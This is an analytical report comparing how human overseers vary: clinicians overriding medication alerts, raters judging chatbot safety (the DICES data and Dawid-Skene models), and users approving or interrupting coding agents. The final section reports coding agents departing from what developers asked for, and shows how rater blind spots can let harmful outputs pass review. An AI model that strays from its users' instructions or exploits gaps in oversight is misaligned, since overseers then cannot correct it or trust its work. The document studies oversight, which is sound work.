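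Each report must give the time, the coordinates and the cause, which the company describes in plain language under headings such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. None of these identifies the driver, so an outsider cannot check whether a few people account for most of a company's reports, as a few commuters did for some of Porsche's corrections.

Companies no longer include precautionary takeovers in these reports to the DMV. Some of those takeovers were early warnings from drivers who knew the car's weak points. The total number of takeovers would also have been a useful check on the new measure. If two companies each had 1,000 takeovers and one reported 300 failures while the other reported 3, a regulator would want to know why. Without the totals, the second company appears to have a better car.

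### Objections and replies

A change of this kind had support from the industry. Companies told the DMV that disengagements had the least direct connection with safety of the available measures. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, welcomed the switch in a letter of December 2025, while complaining that reporting as a whole had grown. Several companies nevertheless wanted a narrower definition of failure. The California DMV rejected their proposals:

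| Company | What it asked for | The DMV's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kodiak (self-driving trucks) | Rely mainly on crash reports; the new definition is vague and could bring disengagement reporting back | Crashes come too late to warn of growing risks, and the new measure concerns objective events instead of "subjective driver actions" |
| Waymo | Count only failures likely to end the trip at once if nobody intervened | This would leave out conditions that need a fallback or remote help but do not immediately end the trip |
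| Nuro (automated driving) | Count only unexpected failures, leaving out planned disengagements and test scenarios | Companies would judge "unexpected" differently, and a foreseeable failure can still be dangerous |
| Tesla | Leave out undefined terms and non-critical events | A narrower scope could miss critical events |

The reply to Waymo is persuasive because a car that loses a sensor and continues at reduced ability may be more dangerous than one that stops. The reply to Nuro is also reasonable, but the same argument applies to the DMV's own definition, since companies can disagree about "reliably" and "sustained" as easily as about "unexpected". Although a sensor failure is an objective event, the reports cover only failures to which a driver responded, so the measure still depends partly on the driver's judgment.

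San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), made the sharpest objection, with input from the city's police and fire departments. It did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements, but it found the new term perhaps even more problematic than the old one, because the new term "appears to be entirely subjective". The complaint has some basis. Software can log when automation switches off without anyone's opinion, whereas under the new rule somebody must diagnose a failure before there is an entry. However, the old rule also required a judgement about what was needed for safety.

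SFMTA asked the California DMV to publish the reporting templates so that outsiders could see whether they made the judgement less subjective, and Waymo had made a similar request. The DMV told Waymo that anyone could have got the templates by asking its contact person during the comment period, and that the templates' data dictionaries, which define each field, would standardise the reports. A dictionary can fix the format of a date or a speed, but it would need worked examples, such as the cyclist above, to make two companies classify the same takeover alike.

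Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted to keep the disengagement reports. He told a public hearing that Waymo's cars had driven cautiously at first but recently made illegal turns and failed to yield. He argued that disengagements and braking were valuable evidence of such behaviour. The California DMV replied that system failures reflect safety-critical incidents more accurately, and that companies would also have to report braking, immobilisations and collisions.

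The classification also matters more now, because a company that applies to expand its driverless testing, for instance to new areas or higher speeds, must submit a list of its system failures from the previous year. The company decides which takeovers count as system failures, although the DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure.

Hard-braking reports depend least on anyone's judgement. Braking meets the threshold if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, where the DMV considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. SFMTA objected that San Francisco has virtually no such roads apart from its freeways. San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving has taken place, would therefore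 contribute almost no braking reports, even though a car travelling below 35 miles per hour can kill a pedestrian.

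## How much clinicians differ in overriding alerts

Prescribing software usually records which clinician responded to each alert, whereas California's new reports on test cars do not identify the driver. One log from outpatient practices contains 157,482 responses by 1,717 clinicians. Five types of alert warned about allergies, drug interactions, duplicate prescriptions, drugs or doses unsuited to the patient's age, and those unsuited to the patient's kidney function (renal alerts). A sixth type suggested a substitute from the formulary, the list of preferred drugs.

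The average override rate was 45.2%. Differences between clinicians accounted for 11% of the variability in responses, which is the figure used for the between-overseer share in the earlier calculations. Yet individual clinicians' override rates ranged from 13.7% to 76.7%, even with the most extreme 5% excluded.

### Why an 11% share allows such a wide range

The 11% and the 63-point range describe the same spread, though the range sounds much larger. The range extends 31.5 points either side of the average. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so the standard deviation is 31.5 / 1.96, or about 16 points. Its square, the variance between clinicians, is about 0.026.

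Each response is either an override or not, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average override rate. With p at 0.452, the variance is about 0.248. Dividing 0.026 by 0.248 gives 10.4%, close to the 11% from the full statistical model.

The share would reach 100% only if every clinician either overrode all alerts or followed all of them. In practice, clinicians override some and follow others, and this variation from one alert to the next makes up most of the total. If we learn that a clinician overrode one alert, the chance that they override another rises only from 45% to about 51%. We therefore learn little about a clinician from one response, but a lot from a few hundred.

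Clinicians differed more over age-based and renal alerts, where the between-overseer share was 25.4% and 24.2% respectively. The average override rate was about 70% for both. At a share of 25%, the design effect limits a clinician's whole record, however long, to the information in about four independent decisions, compared with nine at 11%.

Of the 92 clinicians who received at least ten renal alerts, 36 overrode 90% or more, including nine who overrode all of them. Chance contributes to such high rates when clinicians receive few alerts. For example, a clinician whose long-run override rate is 80% will override at least nine out of ten alerts about 38% of the time. Unlike the model behind the 11% figure, a hospital's ranking of staff by raw override rates doesn't account for this chance variation.

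### Pooled rates and averages over clinicians

*Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* (Slight, Nanji and colleagues, 2013) reports that clinicians at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 52.6% of alerts between 2009 and 2011 (82,899 of 157,483).

This is almost certainly the same log. The alert types match, and the totals differ by one alert. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, count 1,718 prescribers at these practices, one more than the 1,717 above. One clinician who received one alert would account for both differences. But Cho and colleagues also give a larger total of 197,288 alerts, so the researchers evidently did not always extract the data in the same way.

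The two override rates differ mainly because they weight clinicians differently. The 52.6% is pooled over all alerts, so clinicians who receive more alerts count for more, while the 45.2% comes from a model that gives clinicians much more equal weight. For example, suppose one clinician overrides 8 of 20 alerts (40%) and another overrides 108 of 180 (60%). The average of their rates is 50%, but the pooled rate is 58% because the second clinician received most of the alerts.

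| Alerts | Pooled over alerts | Averaged over clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| All six types | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Age-based | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| Renal | 78.0% | 70% |

The pooled rate is higher in every row, so clinicians who received more alerts must have overridden a larger share of them. Cho and colleagues show this directly for renal alerts. The 544 prescribers with 20 or fewer alerts had an average override rate of 70%. The other 40 prescribers received almost half of all renal alerts and overrode 90.5%.

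A hospital needs the pooled rate to know what share of its alerts are overridden. The average of clinicians' individual rates better indicates how a typical clinician would respond. A difference in pooled rates between two alert systems may mostly reflect the behavior of a few busy prescribers.

The overall rates also depend on which alerts people receive. According to Slight and colleagues, clinicians overrode 29.8% of duplicate-drug alerts but 78.0% of renal alerts. Two clinicians who both overrode alerts at exactly these rates would have overall rates of about 39% and 68% if the first received 80% duplicate-drug alerts and 20% renal alerts, and the second the reverse. Part of the 11% may therefore reflect the alerts and not the clinicians. The mix of alert types cannot explain why clinicians differ so much within the renal or age-based alerts, although differences between their patients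 may.

### Which clinicians override more

*The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) looked for clinician characteristics that predict overriding. The study included 478 clinicians from the same practices, after excluding those with fewer than 20 alerts and many who had moved away.

They concluded that doctors in training and doctors with few daily patients override more. This holds for some of their measures, such as overrides per prescription, but that measure also rises when a doctor receives more alerts per prescription. Trainees overrode a slightly smaller share of their alerts than staff physicians did (45% versus 49%), and the number of daily patients made no clear difference to that share.

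Judging by the published test statistics, whether a doctor was a trainee explains only about 1% of the variation in the raw share of alerts overridden, and age explains about 5%. The oldest doctors overrode 57% of their alerts on average, while the younger groups averaged between 45% and 50%. The number of alerts a doctor received was a better predictor; its correlation with the share overridden was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. Trainee status, age and number of alerts therefore leave most of the differences between these doctors unexplained.

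Differences between groups of clinicians vary by site. In an academic emergency department, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that residents, who are still in training, overrode 64% of alerts and faculty 56%, the opposite of the Boston pattern. Nurse practitioners in Boston overrode slightly less than physicians, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but both groups accepted very few, 0.9% and 0.2% respectively.

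The gap between the two cities is much larger. New York clinicians overrode more than 99% of allergy and interaction alerts, compared with about 69% in Boston. Alert quality, how the software recorded acceptance, and clinicians' habits could all contribute. Also, when clinicians override almost every alert, the log can show only small differences between them.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive more alerts tend to override more of them, as we would expect if alerts wear people out. Ancker and colleagues tested this explanation with 1.27 million reminders sent to 112 clinicians. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, for example from 20% to 14%. It also fell by 10%, for example from 20% to 18%, for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician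 had in a year made no measurable difference.

These effects come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they do not show what would happen if a hospital switched some reminders off. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may have sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder is less urgent. Ignoring reminders could also cause repeats, rather than result from them, because a reminder that nobody acts on tends to come back.

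Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, tracked how 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul responded to 2.7 million medication alerts over the first 18 months of a new records system. The alerts appeared beside the prescription without blocking it, and doctors overrode an alert by leaving the order unchanged.

Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts overall, and the rate began to rise after about a year. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increases varied widely, with the middle half of doctors between 1.5 and 9.3 points. Trainees and fellows had larger increases than faculty, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases than those who received fewer.

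Staff turnover cannot explain the rise, because Cha and colleagues included only doctors who had prescribed in every month. They also report no significant software changes, only minor revisions and monthly updates to the drug database. Growing fatigue is a plausible explanation, but so is growing knowledge of which alerts are useless. The New York clinics showed no decline, but that test covered only six new reminders and 46 clinicians, too few to settle the question.

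### Specialties and their patients

Override rates can differ much more between specialties than between trainees and senior doctors. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) studied alerts based on patients' genes at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. Some gene variants slow the breakdown of anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which may increase the risk of side effects. When a clinician prescribed one of these drugs to a patient with such a variant, the software recommended a change.

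Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while rheumatology clinicians overrode 64 of 112 (57%). The rate was 52% in family and internal medicine and 14% for hospital inpatients.

Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had previously been prescribed one of these drugs, but only about 4% for patients who had not. Rheumatology's high override rate may therefore reflect its patients' histories rather than distrust of genetic advice. Suppose that 95% of the rheumatology alerts concerned patients with a previous prescription and none of the emergency alerts did. The two departments would then have override rates of about 57% and 4% even if all their clinicians responded identically to the same kind of patient.

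The real patients probably did not divide so neatly. After allowing for previous use of the drug and other factors, Massmann and colleagues still found that the odds of an override were 2.7 times as high in primary care as in other departments. Previous use multiplied the odds by 39. A doctor may have good reason to continue a drug that the patient has tolerated for years, or may just be renewing it out of routine.

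Their model does not show how much individual clinicians differed. Its intraclass correlation of 0.248 measures how similar the responses were for the same patient, so it is not comparable to the between-overseer share for renal alerts in Boston, though the two figures are almost the same. The 112 rheumatology alerts could have come from a few doctors.

Comparing doctors within one department removes some of the differences between their patients. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that in one emergency department, internal medicine doctors overrode 61% of alerts, surgeons 63% and emergency doctors 64%. These doctors may still have seen different patients, but the gap of about three points suggests that specialty matters much less when people work in the same place.

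### Alerts from machine-learning models

Most of the alerts discussed so far follow fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. Hospitals also use machine-learning models that estimate a patient's risk from many measurements. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workflow as much as to the model itself.

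A late alert can also go unanswered because the clinician is already treating the patient. The same article cites a detection rate for the model of 87% of high-risk patients, which fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Many of the detections therefore came after a clinician had probably begun to suspect an infection.

Clinicians disagree about these systems. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that some complained of false alarms and opaque algorithms, while others valued the predictions when a patient's data were hard to interpret. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainees considered sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. People with such different opinions probably respond at different rates, but the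 13% is a single figure for the whole staff. Everyone may have acknowledged about one alert in eight, or a minority may have acknowledged most of theirs and the rest almost none.

Newer models may still produce many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but only a small proportion of those remaining would be correct.

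### Poor alerts or poor attention

A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad or that clinicians ignore good ones. Reviewers can try to tell these apart by reading the patient's chart and judging whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of overrides. One of them used the Boston log, and its reviewers considered 92% of allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of renal overrides. Combining these figures with the override rates gives:

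| Per 100 alerts | Allergy | Renal |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overrides | 71 | 9 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 6 | 69 |
| Alerts followed | 23 | 22 |

The override rates are nearly identical, at 77% and 78%, but the two kinds of alert need opposite responses. Most allergy alerts were not worth following, often because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, so the hospital should improve or remove them. Most renal alerts deserved more attention than they got. Overrides of renal alerts were the most likely to be mistakes, and these alerts were also among those on which clinicians differed most, so a patient's risk of a mistaken override depended on which clinician saw the alert.

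The percentages depend on the reviewers' criteria. Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 renal overrides from the same practices and period and judged 29% appropriate, more than twice the other figure. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. The alerts and patients also differed, so this range does not measure how much reviewers would disagree about the same case.

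Reviewing only overrides also misses any alerts that clinicians were wrong to follow. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, reviewers examined 200 overridden alerts and 182 that doctors had not overridden, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. At least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were therefore irrelevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general were probably relevant more often. But a doctor who judged every alert in this sample correctly would have overridden about 93% of them.

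The speed of a response gives some indication of attention. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert at a Singapore hospital that asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of the alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second, too quickly for anyone to have assessed the content.

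Wang and colleagues modelled habit as a score that starts at 0 and moves a small step towards 1 after each dismissal, or back towards 0 after any other response. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert, at every level of seniority. This fits a self-reinforcing habit, but doctors who disliked the alert from the start would also build up high scores.

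Doctors may dismiss an alert quickly because they have already read it, not because they are careless. A dismissed catheter alert returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, and the average patient generated about 35 of them. These repeats also inflate the count, since a doctor who opens the record ten times without answering adds ten dismissals for one unresolved question.

Cho and colleagues found no clear evidence that prescribers who override alerts more often do so less appropriately. Among prescribers with more than 20 renal alerts, the 25 who overrode most often rejected 95.0% of their alerts, and the rest rejected 78.9%. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

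Per 100 alerts, this works out to about 27 appropriate and 68 inappropriate overrides for the frequent overriders, against 25 and 54 for the others. Almost all of the frequent overriders' additional overrides were therefore inappropriate, even though their overrides overall were about as likely to be appropriate as anyone else's. Some may have read the warnings and judged the danger smaller, while others may not have read them. Their patients may also have differed. Researchers separating radiologists' skill from their caution have reduced this problem by comparing radiologists who receive similar cases.

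## What annotator disagreement shows and how repeated judgements separate rater from case

When a hundred people rate the same chatbot conversations, a developer can tell strict raters from bad answers. If one rater calls 40% of the conversations unsafe and another calls 15% unsafe, the difference comes from the raters. If almost everyone calls one conversation unsafe, the cause is more likely the chatbot's answer.

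### How far raters differ about the same conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings on this scale in *DICES Dataset*. Raters judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke it into unsafe answers. In one set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. In a second set, 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation.

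The researchers then removed 19 raters from the first set and 13 from the second, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This removed careless work, but it could also exclude someone who sincerely found every conversation safe, so the remaining data may understate how much people differ.

The 104 raters left in the first set gave 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and the conversation was labelled unsafe if any answer was "yes". This rule magnifies small differences in caution. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, and these mistakes are independent, about 15% of harmless conversations are labelled unsafe, compared with 28% if the error rate is 2%.

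Two analyses of DICES estimate how much of the variation comes from the raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined both sets, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used 15,000 ratings by 119 people of 306 conversations from the larger set. Both fitted multilevel models, which give each rater and each conversation its own effect and estimate how widely these effects spread. Their published variances imply roughly these shares:

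| Source of variation | Homan and colleagues | Saakyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 28% | 41% |
| Conversation | 32% | 22% |
| Everything else | 40% | 37% |

"Everything else" includes inconsistency and one person's particular reaction to one conversation. The shares refer to an underlying scale of how unsafe a conversation seems. They would be lower on the yes-or-no scale used for the 11% figure for clinicians, so the figures are not directly comparable.

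Under the second model, a typical rater has about a 15% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign. The chance is 54% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 3% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient. If experts considered the conversation extremely harmful, the typical rater's chance rises only to 38%. Switching from a typical rater to a strict one therefore raises the chance more than switching from a benign conversation to an extremely harmful one.

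Recruiting a balanced group of raters would leave most of this variation in place, because a person's demographic group is a poor predictor of how strict that person is. In the DICES data, age, gender, ethnicity and cultural region together account for only about 13% of the variance between raters. Across the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, demographics alone account for about 5% on average. Homan and colleagues emphasise group differences more. They found, for example, that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women less likely. But adding demographic factors and the phase of data collection to their model raised the share of variation it explained only from 59% to 60%.

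Differences between raters can't be separated from differences between cases unless raters judge some of the same cases. PRISM, another of the eight datasets, contains feedback from about 1,300 people on their own conversations with chatbots. Nobody else rated those conversations, so a strict rater looks the same as a rater whose chatbot answered badly. Most intervention logs also lack this overlap, and regression models can make up for it only with further assumptions.

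### When the reviewers change

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how rater differences can affect a company's own quality figures. They studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on nine aspects, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined in May, reviewed about half of each later batch, and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on average.

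The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The raw average hardly changed over the five months, because the agent improved while a stricter reviewer took over part of the work. After adjusting for the reviewer, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations a month. Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar rise of 0.12.

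Reviewer B's strictness varied with the type of problem. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but the two agreed about frozen video. They differed most where the form asked for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Within the same batches, B's rate of flagging critical failures was also about two percentage points lower than A's. Adding a fixed amount to all of B's scores would therefore correct some of them and distort others.

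The two reviewers scored different recordings from each batch, so the comparison is fair only if the firm handed out recordings without regard to difficulty. The method also can't show which reviewer was right.

AI judges differ in strictness too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 16.7% of the variance in essay scores to the choice of judge. On one set of essays, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all of them correlated about equally well with human scores. A constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone wouldn't notice that it was unusually harsh.

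Some agreement statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, have the opposite weakness of counting differences in strictness as disagreement. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored the same 148 submissions of creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, yet the raters ranked the submissions in moderately similar order (correlations of 0.35 to 0.55). For DICES, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24. That figure alone doesn't show whether the raters disagreed about which conversations were worse or only about how strictly to judge them.

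In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), disagreement depended more on the item than on the annotator in five of seven categories, so annotator strictness isn't always the main cause.

### The Dawid and Skene model

A developer usually wants to know both which outputs are harmful and which raters are strict. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating both, originally developed for errors in patient records. The model assumes that each case has an unobserved true class, such as harmful or harmless. Each rater has an error table giving the chance of each answer for each true class. With two classes, the table can be summarised by a catch rate and a needless-intervention rate. Many papers report *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that the rater passes, instead of the second rate.

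Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful. A strict rater has a catch rate of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and a lenient rater has 0.60 and 0.98. If they err independently, 1,000 outputs will on average divide like this:

| Who flags the output | Harmful | Harmless | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 57 | 3.6 | 94% |
| Only the strict rater | 38 | 176.4 | 18% |
| Only the lenient rater | 3 | 14.4 | 17% |
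| Neither | 2 | 705.6 | 0.3% |

In the second row, the strict rater flags 95 of the 100 harmful outputs, and the lenient rater passes 40% of those, or 38. The strict rater also flags 180 of the 900 harmless outputs, and the lenient rater passes 98% of those, or 176.4. The chance that an output in this row is harmful is 38 / (38 + 176.4), or 18%.

A flag from the lenient rater alone is no stronger evidence of harm than a flag from the strict rater alone. The lenient rater seldom flags an output without reason, but the strict rater seldom misses a harmful one, so an output the strict rater doesn't flag is probably harmless. A developer would overestimate the share of harmful outputs from the strict rater's flag rate (27.5%) and underestimate it from the lenient rater's (7.8%).

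In practice nobody knows the error tables in advance. The model estimates them and the true classes in turn:

1. Give each output a provisional label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate each rater's error table and the overall share of harmful outputs.
3. Use those figures to recalculate each output's chance of being harmful, as in the table above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. An output with a 75% chance of being harmful now counts as three-quarters of a harmful output.

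Statisticians call this the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Suppose a third rater joins, with a catch rate of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The first rounds then go as follows:

| | Majority vote | Second round | Third round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm when everyone but the lenient rater flags an output | 100% | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Share of outputs that are harmful | 11.2% | 10.5% | 10.2% | 10% |
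| Third rater's catch rate | 87% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

The majority vote flatters the third rater at first, because that rater's own votes helped to decide the labels. Later rounds remove the advantage.

By the Hui–Walter arithmetic, two raters are too few to estimate error rates from a single set of outputs unless the analyst has outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to anchor the estimates for two AI labellers. Even with enough raters, the procedure may stop at a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting labels.

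The basic model ignores the difficulty of individual cases. An extension called GLAD, set out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives the chance of a correct label as

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the case is. When β is close to zero, even an able rater is right only about half the time. Other models suit graded ratings. *VetScore* (2026), which concerns AI answers to veterinary questions, estimates each annotator's sensitivity to harm together with the potential harm of each claim, and corrects the scores instead of simply averaging them.

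### Shared blind spots

Dawid and Skene's model requires raters to behave consistently and, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, to make errors independently of one another on outputs of the same true class. Suppose 30 of the 100 harmful outputs contain dangerous medical advice that only a specialist would recognise, so the raters flag them no more often than harmless ones. Their answers then look exactly like answers to 70 harmful and 930 harmless outputs, and the model estimates that 7% are harmful. It also estimates that the strict rater catches 95% of harmful outputs, when the real figure is 72.5%.

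Adding raters with the same gap in their knowledge would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If one specialist joined them and flagged the 30 outputs, the model would probably classify most of those flags as needless because nobody else agreed. Outside labels or planted faults can expose the problem. Estimates of missed faults from two reviewers also depend on the reviewers making errors independently.

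The DICES raters may have had such a blind spot. A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The expert judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. Either the expert noticed dangers that most raters missed, or applied a stricter policy to the same dangers.

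National groups can differ in a similar way. Saakyan and colleagues looked for conversations that a majority of one cultural group would probably call unsafe and a majority of the others would not. They found 130 among the 990 in the larger DICES set, or 13%. Of these, 107 were unsafe only to the group of Indian raters, so a developer who hired only Americans would have passed them as safe. The share falls to 7.5% if the analyst requires a probability of 70% instead of 50%.

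### Whether disagreement is error

Calling such cases blind spots assumes that one side is wrong. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that some disagreement reflects different values and so has no single true label to recover. In their study, three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which here measures how much the ratings depend on the answer rather than the rater, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

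In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons. Their approaches emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Jafari and colleagues call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises" because the average may describe an answer that none of the three would endorse.

The interviews support this conclusion better than the agreement statistics do. On one factor, alpha was −0.20, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. However, differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If three raters each gave every answer their own fixed score without reading it, alpha would be about −0.5. The interviews show that the three psychiatrists had reasons for their ratings, though people may explain their own ratings badly, and a sample of three can't show how common each approach is.

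Homan and colleagues give an example where values and experience seem to matter more than skill. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few raters, the margin of error on this 34-point gap is about 27 points, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration. Still, it would be odd to say that the Black raters had a high needless-intervention rate. Aroyo and colleagues treat such differences as diversity, but concede that disagreement due to sincere beliefs is hard to tell from disagreement due to rater error or poorly designed questions.

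One reply is to define the target as the judgement of a stated population. People may disagree about whether an answer is unsafe, but there is still a correct figure for the share of American adults who would call it unsafe. The raters are then a sample of that population. A rater who is stricter than average is no longer making a mistake, but a sample with too many strict raters still gives a wrong estimate.

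Anyone reporting a reliability figure on this basis has to name the population of raters. On the same 350 DICES conversations, the share of answers labelled unsafe is 26 percentage points higher using the expert's labels than using the raters' majority vote. If a developer switched from one to the other between two versions of a chatbot, the resulting change in the figure could easily exceed any real difference between the versions.

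The figure also depends on how the analyst combines the ratings. Suppose 40% of the population would call each of a chatbot's answers unsafe. Averaging the ratings gives an unsafe share of 40%, while a majority rule gives zero. A third rule counts an answer as unsafe if most members of any one group would object to it. This protects minorities, but the count rises as the analyst divides people into more groups.

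A population's judgement is more useful for questions of offence or taste than for questions of physical harm. Public approval of an answer doesn't determine whether it would make a suicidal person more likely to attempt suicide. If the standard is a written policy, trained raters are a better choice than a sample of the public, and they may agree more closely. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), on average about four out of five experts gave the same rating to an AI-generated image and its prompt. Their agreement shows that they applied the standard similarly, but they could still all miss the same harm.

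## How users of AI agents differ in approving and interrupting

Many raters can judge the same chatbot answer, but two programmers rarely watch an agent take the same action, because they use it for different work. A programmer can also tell a coding agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, while a doctor generally gets whatever alerts the hospital has switched on. The actions counted in an approval rate therefore depend partly on the overseer.

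### What the logs contain

Coding agents leave several kinds of entry. A *turn* here runs from the user's message to the point where the agent stops working.

| Entry | What the user does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | approves or refuses one action | actions that a setting already allows |
| Approval setting | allows some or all actions in advance | whether the user watches anyway |
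| Plan decision | accepts or rejects a proposed way of doing the task | work done without a plan |
| Interruption | stops the agent in the middle of a turn | objections made after the turn |
| Pushback | corrects or rejects the result in the next message | silent corrections and abandoned work |

Interruptions make up only a small share of users' objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so a log of interruptions alone would contain about one in eleven objections.

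The pushback figure is rough. A language model classified the messages, and in a test on 100 of them, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The category also includes messages from users who changed their own minds. But the dataset excludes sessions where the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely, which are some of the worst.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted an agent's departure from what the developer had asked for or meant as a failure only if the developer objected in the chat. They found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, including some from the first release of SWE-chat. The rate fell over time. It may have fallen because the agents improved, or because developers checked less or fixed the code themselves without objecting.

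### Experience and interruptions

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic grouped Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

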